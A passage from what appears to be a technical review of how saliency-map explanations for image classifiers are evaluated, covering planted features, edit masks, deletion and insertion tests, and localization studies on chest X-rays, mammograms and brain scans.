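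The networks trained on images without watermarks had the highest ratios. Their AUC fell from 89.8 on clean images to 84.7 on confounded ones, so the watermark affected their output. A map that highlights the watermark may therefore be faithful, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from it that the network had learned to use the watermark.

An experiment with inverted colours points to one cause of these results. The researchers reversed the pixel values, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones, and trained new networks, which performed about as well as before. With Gradient SHAP and one LRP variant, the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks. Maps from these methods therefore depend partly on whether high values represent bright or dark pixels. Deconvolution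 and the other LRP variant still highlighted the watermark.

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. With every method except deconvolution, brighter images got more saliency on the lightness channel, whether or not brightness had predicted the label in training. Deconvolution responded to the changes only when brightness had predicted the label.

The paper's full title says that feature salience, not task-informativeness, "drives machine learning model explanations". That claim is broader than the evidence, which covers five methods with default settings on one type of CNN. The study did not test Grad-CAM, LIME, RISE or occlusion.

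### Heatmaps scored against an image editor's masks

An image-editing tool can add an object to a realistic photograph, or repaint part of it, in an area marked by a mask that the user supplies. An evaluator can then use this mask as the reference region. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues did this with 368 edited photographs in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (July 2026). Their classifier estimates whether a product photograph from an online marketplace is genuine or AI-generated.

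The mask records where the tool was supposed to change the image, but the tool sometimes made changes elsewhere. In the 183 images where OpenAI's gpt-image-2 inserted an object, a median of 34.5% of the changed area was outside the mask. The medians for the two other tools, which repainted the masked area, were 1.1% and 0.2%. In 37 images, more of the change was outside the mask than inside.

The design also does not ensure that the classifier uses the edit. The researchers had trained it to recognize fully generated images, and it flagged only 75 of the 200 edited photographs in the main comparison as AI-generated. For the other 125, there is little reason to expect the edited region to support that label. Even when the classifier flagged a photograph, it could have relied on traces outside the edit. An earlier version had a nearly perfect area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9999,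 which fell to 0.7254 when the researchers converted the generated images to the file format of the genuine ones. That version had mostly learned to recognize file formats, so a faithful saliency map of it would not need to mark any particular object.

Kuturin and colleagues compared 18 maps, including three controls that don't use the classifier: random noise, a blob in the centre and an edge detector. Pixel average precision, in the table below, measures how well a map ranks pixels inside the mask above those outside it. The region ensemble, the researchers' own method, combines three maps. Attention rollout traces attention weights through the layers of a transformer.

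| Map | Pixel average precision | Share of saliency in the mask | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.075 |
| Centre | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.560 |
| Edge detector | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.650 |
| Region ensemble | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.440 |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.605 |
| Attention rollout | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.420 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.180 | 0.207 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.205 |

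The edge detector scored highest on the pointing game among maps that the researchers could score on all 200 images. RISE scored higher (0.800), but only five of its maps contained any positive saliency, so its score comes from five images. The best method matched the centre blob on pixel average precision. Occlusion put the largest share of its saliency in the mask. It also did well in a separate test that blurred the highlighted regions, where the centre and edge controls did no better than noise.

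A single run of a random baseline can also be misleading. About 17% of the random control's saliency was in the mask, so its peak should have hit the mask in about 17% of images, but it did so in only 7.5%. An evaluator could avoid this by averaging over many random maps or calculating the expected score from the mask's area.

The size of the edit also affected the comparison with the centre blob. The region ensemble beat the blob on the 58 small edits (0.336 to 0.290) but lost on the eight largest (0.743 to 0.925). Large edits nearly always include the centre of the picture, so scores still need to be corrected for size and position when an editing tool replaces the annotator.

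### Which conclusions change

Saliency methods rank differently under different references. Guided Backpropagation came third of six on one network in the Weighting Game, which uses human outlines, but was among the four methods that failed throughout on TextBox. Integrated Gradients came last of seven in Aksoy's test on skin lesions but was among the best on TextBox. Fresz and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients was mostly close to chance on the mosaics, although it did better on cats and cars. Grad-CAM++ had the highest IoU with object masks in Somani and Prasad's comparison on everyday scenes but barely beat noise in pixel average precision on the edit masks.

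These comparisons also differ in their networks and images, so the reference is not the only possible cause. Even with the same kind of reference, a ranking can be fairly stable for one network and much less stable for another. Fresz and colleagues measured how consistent the methods' ranking by Focus score was across individual mosaics, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. For ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 on the mosaics of cats and cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet. For the smaller VGG-11, it was below 0.6 on every dataset.

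The methods also look worse in absolute terms. A map can score well on an ordinary photograph by highlighting its one prominent object. TextBox and the mosaics add other objects that the map should not highlight, but many methods highlight them anyway. Fresz and colleagues also used negative saliency, which marks evidence against a class. They measured specificity, the share of the saliency on the non-target photographs that is negative. The best average specificity for ResNet-50 on the ImageNet mosaics was below 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

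The watermark experiment most directly undermines the belief that a hit shows what the network learned to use. A localization test with the watermark as its reference would give similar scores to networks that had learned it as a shortcut and networks that had not. The same problem appears in TextBox, where Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule. The large box sometimes looked most important when it had no effect on the label, so a developer who saw only the maps could not tell which rule the network had learned.

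### Are planted features too conspicuous?

Conspicuous planted features, such as a white box on a black background, are easier to find than most real evidence. Clark and colleagues warn that such features, including artificial lesions in medical images, can inflate a method's score. They call for benchmarks in which the informative feature blends into its surroundings.

This objection is strongest when the planted feature always determines the label, because a method that simply finds prominent objects will then score well. It is weaker when the same feature, such as a watermark, matters to one network but not to another, because a method that marks it for both fails to distinguish them. Yang and Kim, Kim and colleagues, and Clark and colleagues all include such comparisons, so their designs can reveal a method's preference for conspicuous objects, though they can also give high scores to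 methods that have it.

Kim and colleagues also made the TextBox objects less conspicuous by replacing the black background with random noise or photographs of baseball stadiums. The networks still learned the rules, with 93% to 99% accuracy on the stadium images. The methods' lowest scores across combinations fell with either background, and with the stadiums they were far below 0.5 for every method, even under the simple rules. The black backgrounds had therefore made the methods look better than they would in more realistic scenes.

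### Do the results transfer to natural images?

Kim and colleagues suggest, based on the stadium results, that TextBox scores are roughly an upper bound on performance in more complicated real-world settings. This is plausible for the backgrounds they tested but hard to extend to photographs in general. The objects were still tiny white shapes, and a method with a coarse grid may do better on a dog that fills a third of the picture than on a 4 by 4 box. Networks trained to recognize hundreds of classes may also combine evidence differently from networks trained on one artificial rule.

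TextBox failure rates may not apply to ImageNet classifiers, because nobody knows how often those classifiers follow rules like "use the glove if a hitter is present, otherwise use the bat". But the experiments show that a method can fail even on a simple task where the right answer is known. Trusting the same method on a harder task requires evidence that it works better there.

The watermark study is closer to ordinary use because its images are real photographs, but the researchers did not control the evidence in the cats and dogs themselves. The edited marketplace photographs are even more realistic, but they provide the weakest guarantee that the classifier uses the marked region. Planting a feature that determines the label gives a much stronger guarantee, but it requires training a new network. A hospital checking a classifier it already uses cannot do this without replacing the classifier,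 so it has to change the images and see how the output changes.

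## References measured by changing the image and watching the output

If the probability of "pneumonia" falls when someone blurs the lower left lung on an X-ray, the classifier's output depends on that part of the image. Some evaluators use the saliency map to choose which pixels to alter, then score the map by the effect on the output. Others choose regions without looking at the map, alter them, and compare the map with the measured effects. In both approaches, the way the evaluator alters the image can change which map scores best.

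### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed alongside RISE, has four steps:

1. Rank the image's pixels by their saliency values.
2. Replace the highest-ranked few percent with a fill-in value, such as black, and record the classifier's probability for the class.
3. Replace the next few percent, record the probability again, and continue until nothing of the image is left.
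4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

In the notation of Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, the score is

$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P\big(c \mid x_{\setminus \text{top-}f}\big)\,df$$

where $x_{\setminus \text{top-}f}$ is the image without the fraction $f$ of its pixels that the map ranks highest. A low score is good, because the probability falls early if the map ranks the pixels that the classifier relies on first. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good. The two tests together also go by the name Alteration Game.

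Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "car", and the two tests produce these values:

| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability during deletion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability during insertion | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion score of 0.26 and an insertion score of 0.76. Neither calculation uses a box around the car, so if the classifier relies on the road, a map that marks the road can score well, although it would count as a miss in the pointing game.

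IROF (Iterative Removal of Features) removes superpixels instead of single pixels. The evaluator ranks the superpixels by average saliency, removes them one at a time, and divides the class probability after each removal by the probability for the intact image. The score is the area above the curve, so higher is better. If removing superpixels produced the deletion curve in the table, IROF would be 1 − 0.26/0.9, or 0.71. Without the division, images the classifier was unsure about would get good scores just because their curves start low.

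### Filling the gap and combining the two orders

A black hole in an image can itself contain information. If a map marks a round object exactly and the evaluator paints those pixels black, the classifier may still recognize the object from the round hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) designed ROAD (Remove and Debias), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, to make the hole harder to see. ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise:

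$$x_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{4 direct neighbours}} x \;+\; \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{4 diagonal neighbours}} x \;+\; \text{noise}$$

Many of the neighbours are also missing, so the program solves these equations for all removed pixels at once, and the filled area blends smoothly into its surroundings. The evaluator removes pixels in both orders, most important first and least important first, and tracks the classifier's accuracy over many images.

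The two orders are closely related to deletion and insertion. An image with its top 20% restored is the same as the image with its bottom 80% removed, provided that both tests use the same fill-in value. Insertion is therefore deletion with the least important pixels going first. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, subtract one area from the other and call the result the symmetric relevance gain:

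$$\text{SRG} = \text{area}_{\text{least important first}} - \text{area}_{\text{most important first}}$$

In the car example, the symmetric score is 0.76 − 0.26 = 0.50. A random ranking scores zero on average because its order makes no difference, so zero is the chance level. Blücher and colleagues compared 40 ways of filling in removed pixels. With only one removal order, different fills ranked saliency methods in contradictory ways, but the symmetric score gave consistent rankings.

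### Swapping regions until the class changes

An evaluator can also replace part of an image with part of another. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) start with two images that the classifier labels differently, such as photographs of two bird species. They look for the smallest set of cells in the first image that they can replace with cells from the second to make the classifier switch to the second label. Their faster search tries every pair of cells, keeps the swap that most raises the probability of the second label, and repeats until the label changes.

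The replaced cells can serve as a reference for a saliency map that needs no human annotation. But they show why the classifier chose one label over a specific alternative, so they depend on the second image. If the two birds differ only in their beaks, the reference will probably be the beak, even if the classifier also needs the wings to tell either bird from an aeroplane.

Goyal and colleagues swap cells of the network's feature maps, which requires access to its internals. An evaluator who can only submit images would have to paste in patches of pixels, which leaves visible seams. The other tests work on a black-box classifier, although they differ in what it must return:

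| Test | What the evaluator needs from the classifier | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion or insertion | Probability of the class | One per step, often about 20 |
| IROF | Probability of the class | One per superpixel, for example 70 |
| Symmetric relevance gain | Probability of the class | Two full curves |
| Hiding one patch at a time | Probability or class score | One per patch, for example 256 |
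| Swapping feature-map cells | Feature maps and the layers after them | Depends on the search |
| Editing a marked region | The label | A few, plus an editing program |

If a service returns only labels, the evaluator can still draw a deletion curve for a whole dataset by counting how many images keep their label at each step.

### How the fill-in value affects the score

A network trained on intact photographs has probably never seen one with a third of its pixels blacked out. Its output may change because the image is strange, not because the removed pixels were evidence for the class. To address this, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the network be retrained on images with pixels removed in the same way. But retraining produces a different network from the one whose map the evaluator wants to check.

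Jia and colleagues measured how much the fill matters. They trained four networks to recognize defect patterns on wafer maps, which show the chips that failed on a disc of silicon. They paired each network with a saliency method suited to its structure. ViT-Tiny, a transformer, got Attention Rollout, and the other three got Grad-CAM. Then they ran the deletion test on 198 images, once replacing pixels with zeros and once with a blurred version of the image:

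| Network and method | Deletion score with zeros | Deletion score with blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Lower scores are better, so ViT-Tiny scores best by a wide margin with zeros, while ResNet18 scores best with blur. Jia and colleagues describe this as a reversal that leaves ViT-Tiny last, but their figures put Swin-Tiny slightly behind it. Blurring may leave part of the defect pattern visible. Zeros are a natural choice for wafer maps, where zero means no chip, but ordinary photographs and X-rays often have no such value.

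In the main experiment, with three trained copies of each network and 594 images, ViT-Tiny scored 0.693 on insertion and 0.211 on deletion. Both tests used zeros for missing pixels, so its symmetric relevance gain is the difference between the two scores, 0.48. The gain is 0.05 for Swin-Tiny, 0.04 for ResNet18 and −0.01 for DenseNet121. By this measure, the Grad-CAM maps ranked the pixels hardly better than a random order would. One possible reason is that, for ResNet18, Grad-CAM marked nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect.

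The fill can also favour a saliency method that works like the test. RISE makes its maps by darkening parts of the image and watching the output. On the wafers, it had the best deletion scores with all four networks, from 0.09 to 0.13. But on photographs of manufactured products, Grad-CAM beat RISE on deletion for all three networks that used it.

### Disagreement between the tests

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested perturbation scores the way psychologists test questionnaires, by checking whether a score ranks saliency methods consistently across images and whether different scores for the same property agree. Both kinds of agreement were often low, and the results also depended on the fill-in value. Changing a detail of the test could therefore change which method was rated most faithful.

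More recent networks show similar disagreement. Jia and colleagues also tested their four pairs on MVTec AD, a set of product photographs with pixel-level outlines of the defects. The networks had to tell good products from defective ones, and the scores come from 200 photographs of defective products:

| Network and method | Deletion | Insertion | IoU with the defect outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.846 | 0.133 |
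| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.909 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.944 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.770 | 0.855 | 0.244 |

ResNet18 ranks first on deletion and last on insertion, possibly because black patches make a product look defective. If a network keeps predicting "defective" as the evaluator removes pixels, both its curves stay high regardless of the map. Subtracting deletion from insertion removes some of this effect and gives 0.43 for ResNet18, 0.40 for Swin-Tiny, 0.27 for DenseNet121 and 0.09 for ViT-Tiny.

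ViT-Tiny thus has the best overlap with the defects and the worst result on the symmetric score. An engineer who chose a network and its map by overlap would pick the pair whose map least reflects what changes the output. The evidence is limited because Jia and colleagues trained each network only once on this dataset and the pairs differ in both network and saliency method.

Deletion and insertion also use only the order of the saliency values, not their size. Suppose one map gives the lesion 0.99 and a rib 0.01, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both maps rank the lesion first, so they get identical curves. But on a heatmap, only the lesion would appear to matter in the first, while both would appear to matter about equally in the second. An energy-based localization score would give the two maps different scores. A good deletion score therefore does not guarantee that a heatmap's colours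 show the regions' relative importance accurately.

Hiding one patch at a time gives a reference with a magnitude for each patch, but it introduces other choices. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested vision-language models by covering each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray with grey and recording the change in the model's preference for its answer. They then compared the resulting map with the model's attention weights. For the basic version of MedGemma, a medical model, the rank correlation on the PadChest dataset was −0.10 if they kept the sign of each change and −0.26 if they used only its size. On VinDr-CXR, it was +0.06.

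These figures don't support the belief that the attention maps show what drives the answer. They don't firmly establish a negative relation either, because the sign of the relation varies with the dataset. Hiding one patch at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. If there is fluid on both sides of the chest and either side is enough for the answer "effusion", covering one side changes the output little, so the patches there look unimportant.

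Sadanandan and Behzadan included two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers as positive controls. They reported overlap with radiologists' masks and, for a DenseNet, insertion test results. The DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps had an insertion score of 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order. The difference of 0.024 is statistically clear but tiny, and it equals the upper limit that the paper gives for the vision-language models. The insertion test therefore barely separates the control from the models that the researchers judge to have failed.

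### Brain scans scored both ways

Testing the same networks for both localization and faithfulness can show more about how the two are related. Akter and colleagues did this for brain tumours, comparing an ordinary network with one trained to produce Grad-CAM maps that move with the image. They split 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients into five parts, keeping each patient's slices together, and used each part once as the test set. They did not use the radiologists' tumour outlines in training. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the five parts.

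| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
| Pointing game | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Share of saliency in the tumour | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

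Both localization scores rose for each of the three tumour types. A developer who looked only at these scores would report that the explanations had improved. But the perturbation scores did not improve consistently, and the changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the variation between test sets. This suggests that faithfulness did not clearly improve, but it is weaker evidence that faithfulness got worse.

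The insertion and deletion scores rose by the same amount, so the difference between them is 0.37 for both networks. If the two tests used the same fill, the symmetric relevance gain did not change. The simplest explanation is that the second network stays more confident on altered images in general, which would raise both curves even if its maps ranked the pixels no better than the first network's maps did.

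The results also differed widely between tumour types, which the averages don't show. For meningiomas, insertion got worse (0.96 to 0.90), while deletion improved (0.69 to 0.41) and so did IROF (0.44 to 0.53). For gliomas, insertion improved (0.81 to 0.92) and IROF fell slightly (0.42 to 0.39). Since deletion improved for meningiomas but got worse overall, it must have worsened for at least one of the other two types. A study that used only one tumour type and one measure could therefore have reported either an improvement or a decline, depending on which it chose.

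Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should report localization and faithfulness separately. Their results support this advice, but they come from one dataset, one type of network, one saliency method and one random seed. The five test sets show how results vary between patients, but not how they would vary between training runs with different seeds. The dataset's non-tumour cues may also make localization and faithfulness diverge more than they would in other datasets.

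The researchers trained for maps that move with the image but did not measure how well the maps did this. Some training crops kept as little as 8% of the image and may have cut off relevant anatomy, so a crop and its original did not always contain the same evidence.

### Training on masks

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, report that localization and faithfulness can improve together. Their method uses object masks during training. For each image, it computes the average Grad-CAM value inside the mask, $\alpha$, and outside it, $\beta$:

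$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i H_i M_i}{\sum_i M_i}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_i H_i(1-M_i)}{\sum_i (1-M_i)}$$

Here $H_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, and $M_i$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. The training objective adds a multiple of $\beta - \alpha$ to the usual classification loss, which rewards the network for moving saliency onto the object.

Hundal and colleagues trained six types of network on breast ultrasound scans, photographs of pets and photographs of flowers. They compared CAMAL mainly with networks that learned from rougher regions produced by CLIP, a general model that matches images with text. On the ultrasound scans, the saliency maps' average IoU with the masks was 34% to 43% for CAMAL and 2% to 3% for the comparison networks. On the pets, it was 67% to 80% for CAMAL and 3% to 5% for the comparison networks. When the researchers removed pixels in the order given by the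 maps, the area under the curve was 39% lower for CAMAL, and when they restored pixels, it was 35.3% higher.

This is a counterexample to the idea that localization gains never come with better perturbation scores. But the comparison networks were easy to beat. On the pet photographs, even a map that marked the whole picture would usually have an IoU far above 5%. The comparison maps mostly marked the edges of the pictures, and removing the edges of a pet photograph will lower almost any classifier's confidence less than removing the pet. Hundal and colleagues report similar advantages over ordinary training, but the 39% and 35.3% don't measure those advantages.

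The removal test also does not show whether the training changed what the networks rely on or changed only their maps. Researchers could check by removing the masked object from the images and giving the edited images to an ordinarily trained network. If its confidence fell as fast as the CAMAL network's, the ordinary network already relied on the object, and the training mainly improved the map. The accuracy results are some evidence that the networks themselves changed. Average accuracy was higher with CAMAL than with ordinary training in 16 of 18 combinations of network and dataset, and for one network on the ultrasound scans it rose from 71.9% to 83.8%.

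The results of CAMAL and the brain-scan study are compatible because the experiments differed. CAMAL's training used the correct regions directly, its comparison maps were very poor, and the objects in its photographs define the classes. The brain-scan study never used the tumour outlines in training, and its comparison maps came from the ordinary network.

Some researchers treat overlap with human annotations as faithfulness. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained 224 networks on chest X-rays, covering seven findings, eight versions of the loss and four settings for its strength. Every version except the ordinary loss penalized saliency outside the radiologists' boxes. They report that this training can substantially improve "spatial faithfulness" without much loss of accuracy.

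The study's three explanation measures all compare the map with the boxes. They are the share of the brightest half of the pixels that lies inside the boxes, the share of all saliency inside the boxes, and the share of boxes in which at least 1% of the pixels are bright. None of them involves changing the X-ray and checking the output, so this report counts them as localization metrics. The study doesn't show whether the networks came to rely more on the marked regions.

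These results are mixed even for localization. As the researchers gave the penalty more weight, the share of all saliency inside the boxes rose, but the other two measures fell, including the share of the brightest pixels inside the boxes, which the penalty was meant to increase. Median accuracy stayed about the same, which could mean that the networks kept using the same evidence while their maps changed, or that they switched to other evidence that was equally useful.

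### Keeping only the cases where the expert's region matters

Another possibility is to use the radiologist's box as a reference only after checking that it matters to the model. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, did this for six openly available models that answer questions about images. They are not ordinary classifiers, but each question asks whether a finding is present, so the answer is yes or no. The questions and boxes come from three chest X-ray datasets. For each model, a question has to pass three checks:

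1. The model answers the question about the original X-ray correctly.
2. RadEdit, a program that repaints parts of X-rays, removes the finding from the box, and the model changes its answer.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the box, once with the instruction to show no sign of this finding and once with the instruction to show no abnormality, and the model keeps its answer both times.

Only about 1.5% to 20% of the questions passed, depending on the model and dataset, leaving 1,880 cases with direct answers. Another 2,060 came from a version where the models reasoned step by step before answering. Gemma3-4B, a general-purpose model, answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly in direct mode, but only 3% passed all three checks. Every question concerned a finding that was present, so a model could get many right by tending to say yes. For most of the correct answers, the radiologist's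 box was therefore not a verified reference for what the model used.

A case can be rejected even if the model relied on the box, because RadEdit may have failed to remove the finding or there may have been enough evidence both inside and outside the box. A case that passes shows that the model's answer depended on something in the box and that repainting the rest of the X-ray did not change it. The model may still have relied on only part of the box, or on something outside it as well.

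Xiong and colleagues then scored 11 existing saliency methods on the remaining cases, along with a new method of their own, MedFocus. It blacks out anatomical regions such as the left lung one at a time and selects the region whose loss most lowers the probability of the model's answer. The table gives the average IoU with the verified boxes for some of the methods, in percent:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
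|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Attention Rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Among the 11 existing methods, gradient-weighted attention came first on two of the three datasets. But the regions it marked covered 99.9% to 100% of the box area, and only 8% to 39% of the marked area lay inside the boxes. It must have marked very large areas, perhaps nearly the whole X-ray in many cases. Checking that the box matters to the model does not correct for the overlap that large regions get by chance.

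Xiong and colleagues compare the 11 methods only on the cases that passed the checks, so the study does not show whether the checks changed the ranking of the methods. They also applied MedFocus to the rejected cases. Its overlap with the boxes was generally lowest when the model had answered incorrectly, higher when the answer was correct but failed a later check, and highest for the cases that passed. This would be expected if the models used the areas inside the boxes more in the cases that passed. However, the checks also favoured findings that cover a larger part of the chest, which raises the overlap expected by chance. In ImaGenome, findings that spanned more than two anatomical regions made up 27.8% of the original questions and 44.7% of those that passed.

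Changing the cutoff changed the ranking, even though the models and boxes stayed the same. With one fixed cutoff for all methods, occlusion had an average IoU of 20.4% across the datasets, against 14.0% for the weights of a single attention head and 13.2% for Integrated Gradients. When the researchers used 144 separate questions to choose the best cutoff for each method and model, Integrated Gradients rose to 26.4%, just ahead of occlusion at 25.8% and the attention head at 25.3%.

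MedFocus stayed well ahead at 37.9%, but part of its lead may come from its design. It chooses among regions that ImaGenome defines, and it did best on that dataset. Its results also varied with the fill. On a subset of the cases, its IoU with the verified boxes was 45.6% when it blacked out regions, 41.1% when RadEdit painted healthy tissue into them, and 32.2% when RadEdit painted in a different disease. Blacking out regions worked best even though healthy tissue looks more natural and the researchers had used RadEdit to remove the findings when they selected the cases. A more realistic fill is therefore not always better for finding the region that matters.

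## How well maps find abnormalities, and whether good maps accompany correct diagnoses

Medical researchers have used radiologists' outlines to test whether a saliency map locates an abnormality better than an uninformative map would, whether it does so as well as a radiologist, and whether a diagnosis is more likely to be correct when the map matches the outline.

Maps can locate abnormalities well even if good maps are no more common with correct diagnoses than with wrong ones. Suppose a classifier's maps outline the heart perfectly on every X-ray. They would locate every enlarged heart as well as a radiologist would, but they would be just as accurate when the heart is a normal size and the classifier has wrongly called it enlarged.

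### Finding the abnormality at all

Arun, Gaw and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of this kind in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; final version published in a radiology journal in 2021). They used two public sets of chest X-rays: 10,675 images for pneumothorax with pixel-level outlines, and 14,863 for pneumonia with bounding boxes. They trained two CNNs, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, to detect each condition, and made saliency maps with eight methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients with and without smoothing, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM (which combines the previous two), and XRAI.

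The localization score is the area under the precision-recall curve. The evaluator lowers a saliency cutoff step by step and marks all pixels above it. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the annotated region, and recall is the share of the region that is marked. A map that ranks every pixel in the region above every pixel outside it scores 1, while a random map scores about the region's share of the image.

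Arun and colleagues also used a stricter baseline than a random map. They averaged all the outlines or boxes from the training and validation images and used that average as the map for every test X-ray. As a high benchmark, they trained networks on the outlines or boxes themselves, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients (lowest-scoring method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
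| Average of earlier annotations | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (highest-scoring method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to localize | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI located disease better than the average of earlier annotations, which is the same map for every patient. On pneumonia, the other seven methods scored below this average. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were statistically indistinguishable from it, and the remaining four scored worse.

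The researchers also scored maps from networks with random weights. On pneumonia, training made no significant difference to the scores of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The two smoothed gradient methods scored higher on the random network than on the trained one. Some of the overlap in these maps evidently came from the X-ray and the method rather than from what the network had learned about pneumonia.

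Three other tests used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to measure how similar pairs of maps were. One repeated the weight-randomization test. A method passed if the map from the fully randomized network resembled the original map less than the maps of two randomly chosen X-rays resembled each other. The repeatability test compared maps from two separately trained copies of InceptionV3, and the reproducibility test compared maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. The table shows which methods passed against the lower of the researchers' baselines.

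| Test | Baseline to beat | Passed on pneumothorax | Passed on pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | Average of earlier annotations | XRAI | XRAI |
| Weight randomization | Similarity of maps for different X-rays | Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | All except Integrated Gradients and XRAI |
| Repeatability | SSIM of 0.5 | XRAI, Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM, XRAI, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM |
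| Reproducibility | SSIM of 0.5 | None | Grad-CAM, XRAI, Guided Grad-CAM |

No method passed all four tests on either dataset. XRAI, the best at localization, failed the randomization test on both. Its maps still overlapped the abnormalities significantly better with trained networks than with random ones, so Arun and colleagues overstate the result when they interpret it as showing that XRAI's maps don't depend on what the network has learned.

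The baselines for repeatability and reproducibility are weaker than the one for localization. Arun and colleagues chose an SSIM of 0.5 because it is the midpoint between 0 and 1, but two unrelated maps can score near zero if both are noisy, or above 0.5 if both are mostly dark. Their upper baseline, an SSIM of 0.976 between two U-Nets on pneumothorax, may be high largely because the U-Nets' outputs are blank over most of the image. It is also unclear whether maps from different networks should agree. If one network relies on the edge of the lung and another on a chest tube, faithful maps of the two will differ.

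Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or segmentation network to locate disease. Their results support this advice well, though such networks need annotated training images. The results are weaker evidence on whether the maps show what a classifier relies on. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may use features outside the annotated regions, such as a chest tube or signs that the patient was too ill to leave the ward.

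### Mammograms and three-dimensional scans

Mammography has produced similarly modest scores. In *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods* (2024), Cerekci, Alis and colleagues collected mammograms from 2,992 women at three hospitals, half of whom had breast cancer confirmed by pathology. Three radiologists used the pathology reports to draw boxes around the cancers by consensus. The researchers trained a ResNet50 on three quarters of the women and ran the pointing game on the rest, with a 15-pixel tolerance margin on 512-by-512 images.

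Grad-CAM hit the cancer in 41% of cases, Eigen-CAM in 35% and Grad-CAM++ in 30%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Eigen-CAM builds its map from the main pattern of variation in the last feature maps. Cancers usually occupy a small part of the breast, so these scores are probably above chance, but the study did not compare them with scores from an uninformative map.

The network's design may also have lowered the scores. Each mammogram has two views of the breast, one from above and one from the side, and the network took them as two channels of a single image. A standard ResNet merges its channels in the first layer, so Grad-CAM would produce one map for both views. A cancer usually appears at different positions in the two views, so a single peak would often hit it in only one.

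Maps of three-dimensional scans can be even worse. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet without knowing which model had produced them. He judged that 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion and that none pointed accurately to its core. These ratings come from one radiologist and cover one network, which the paper used as a baseline for its own method.

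### Comparison with other radiologists

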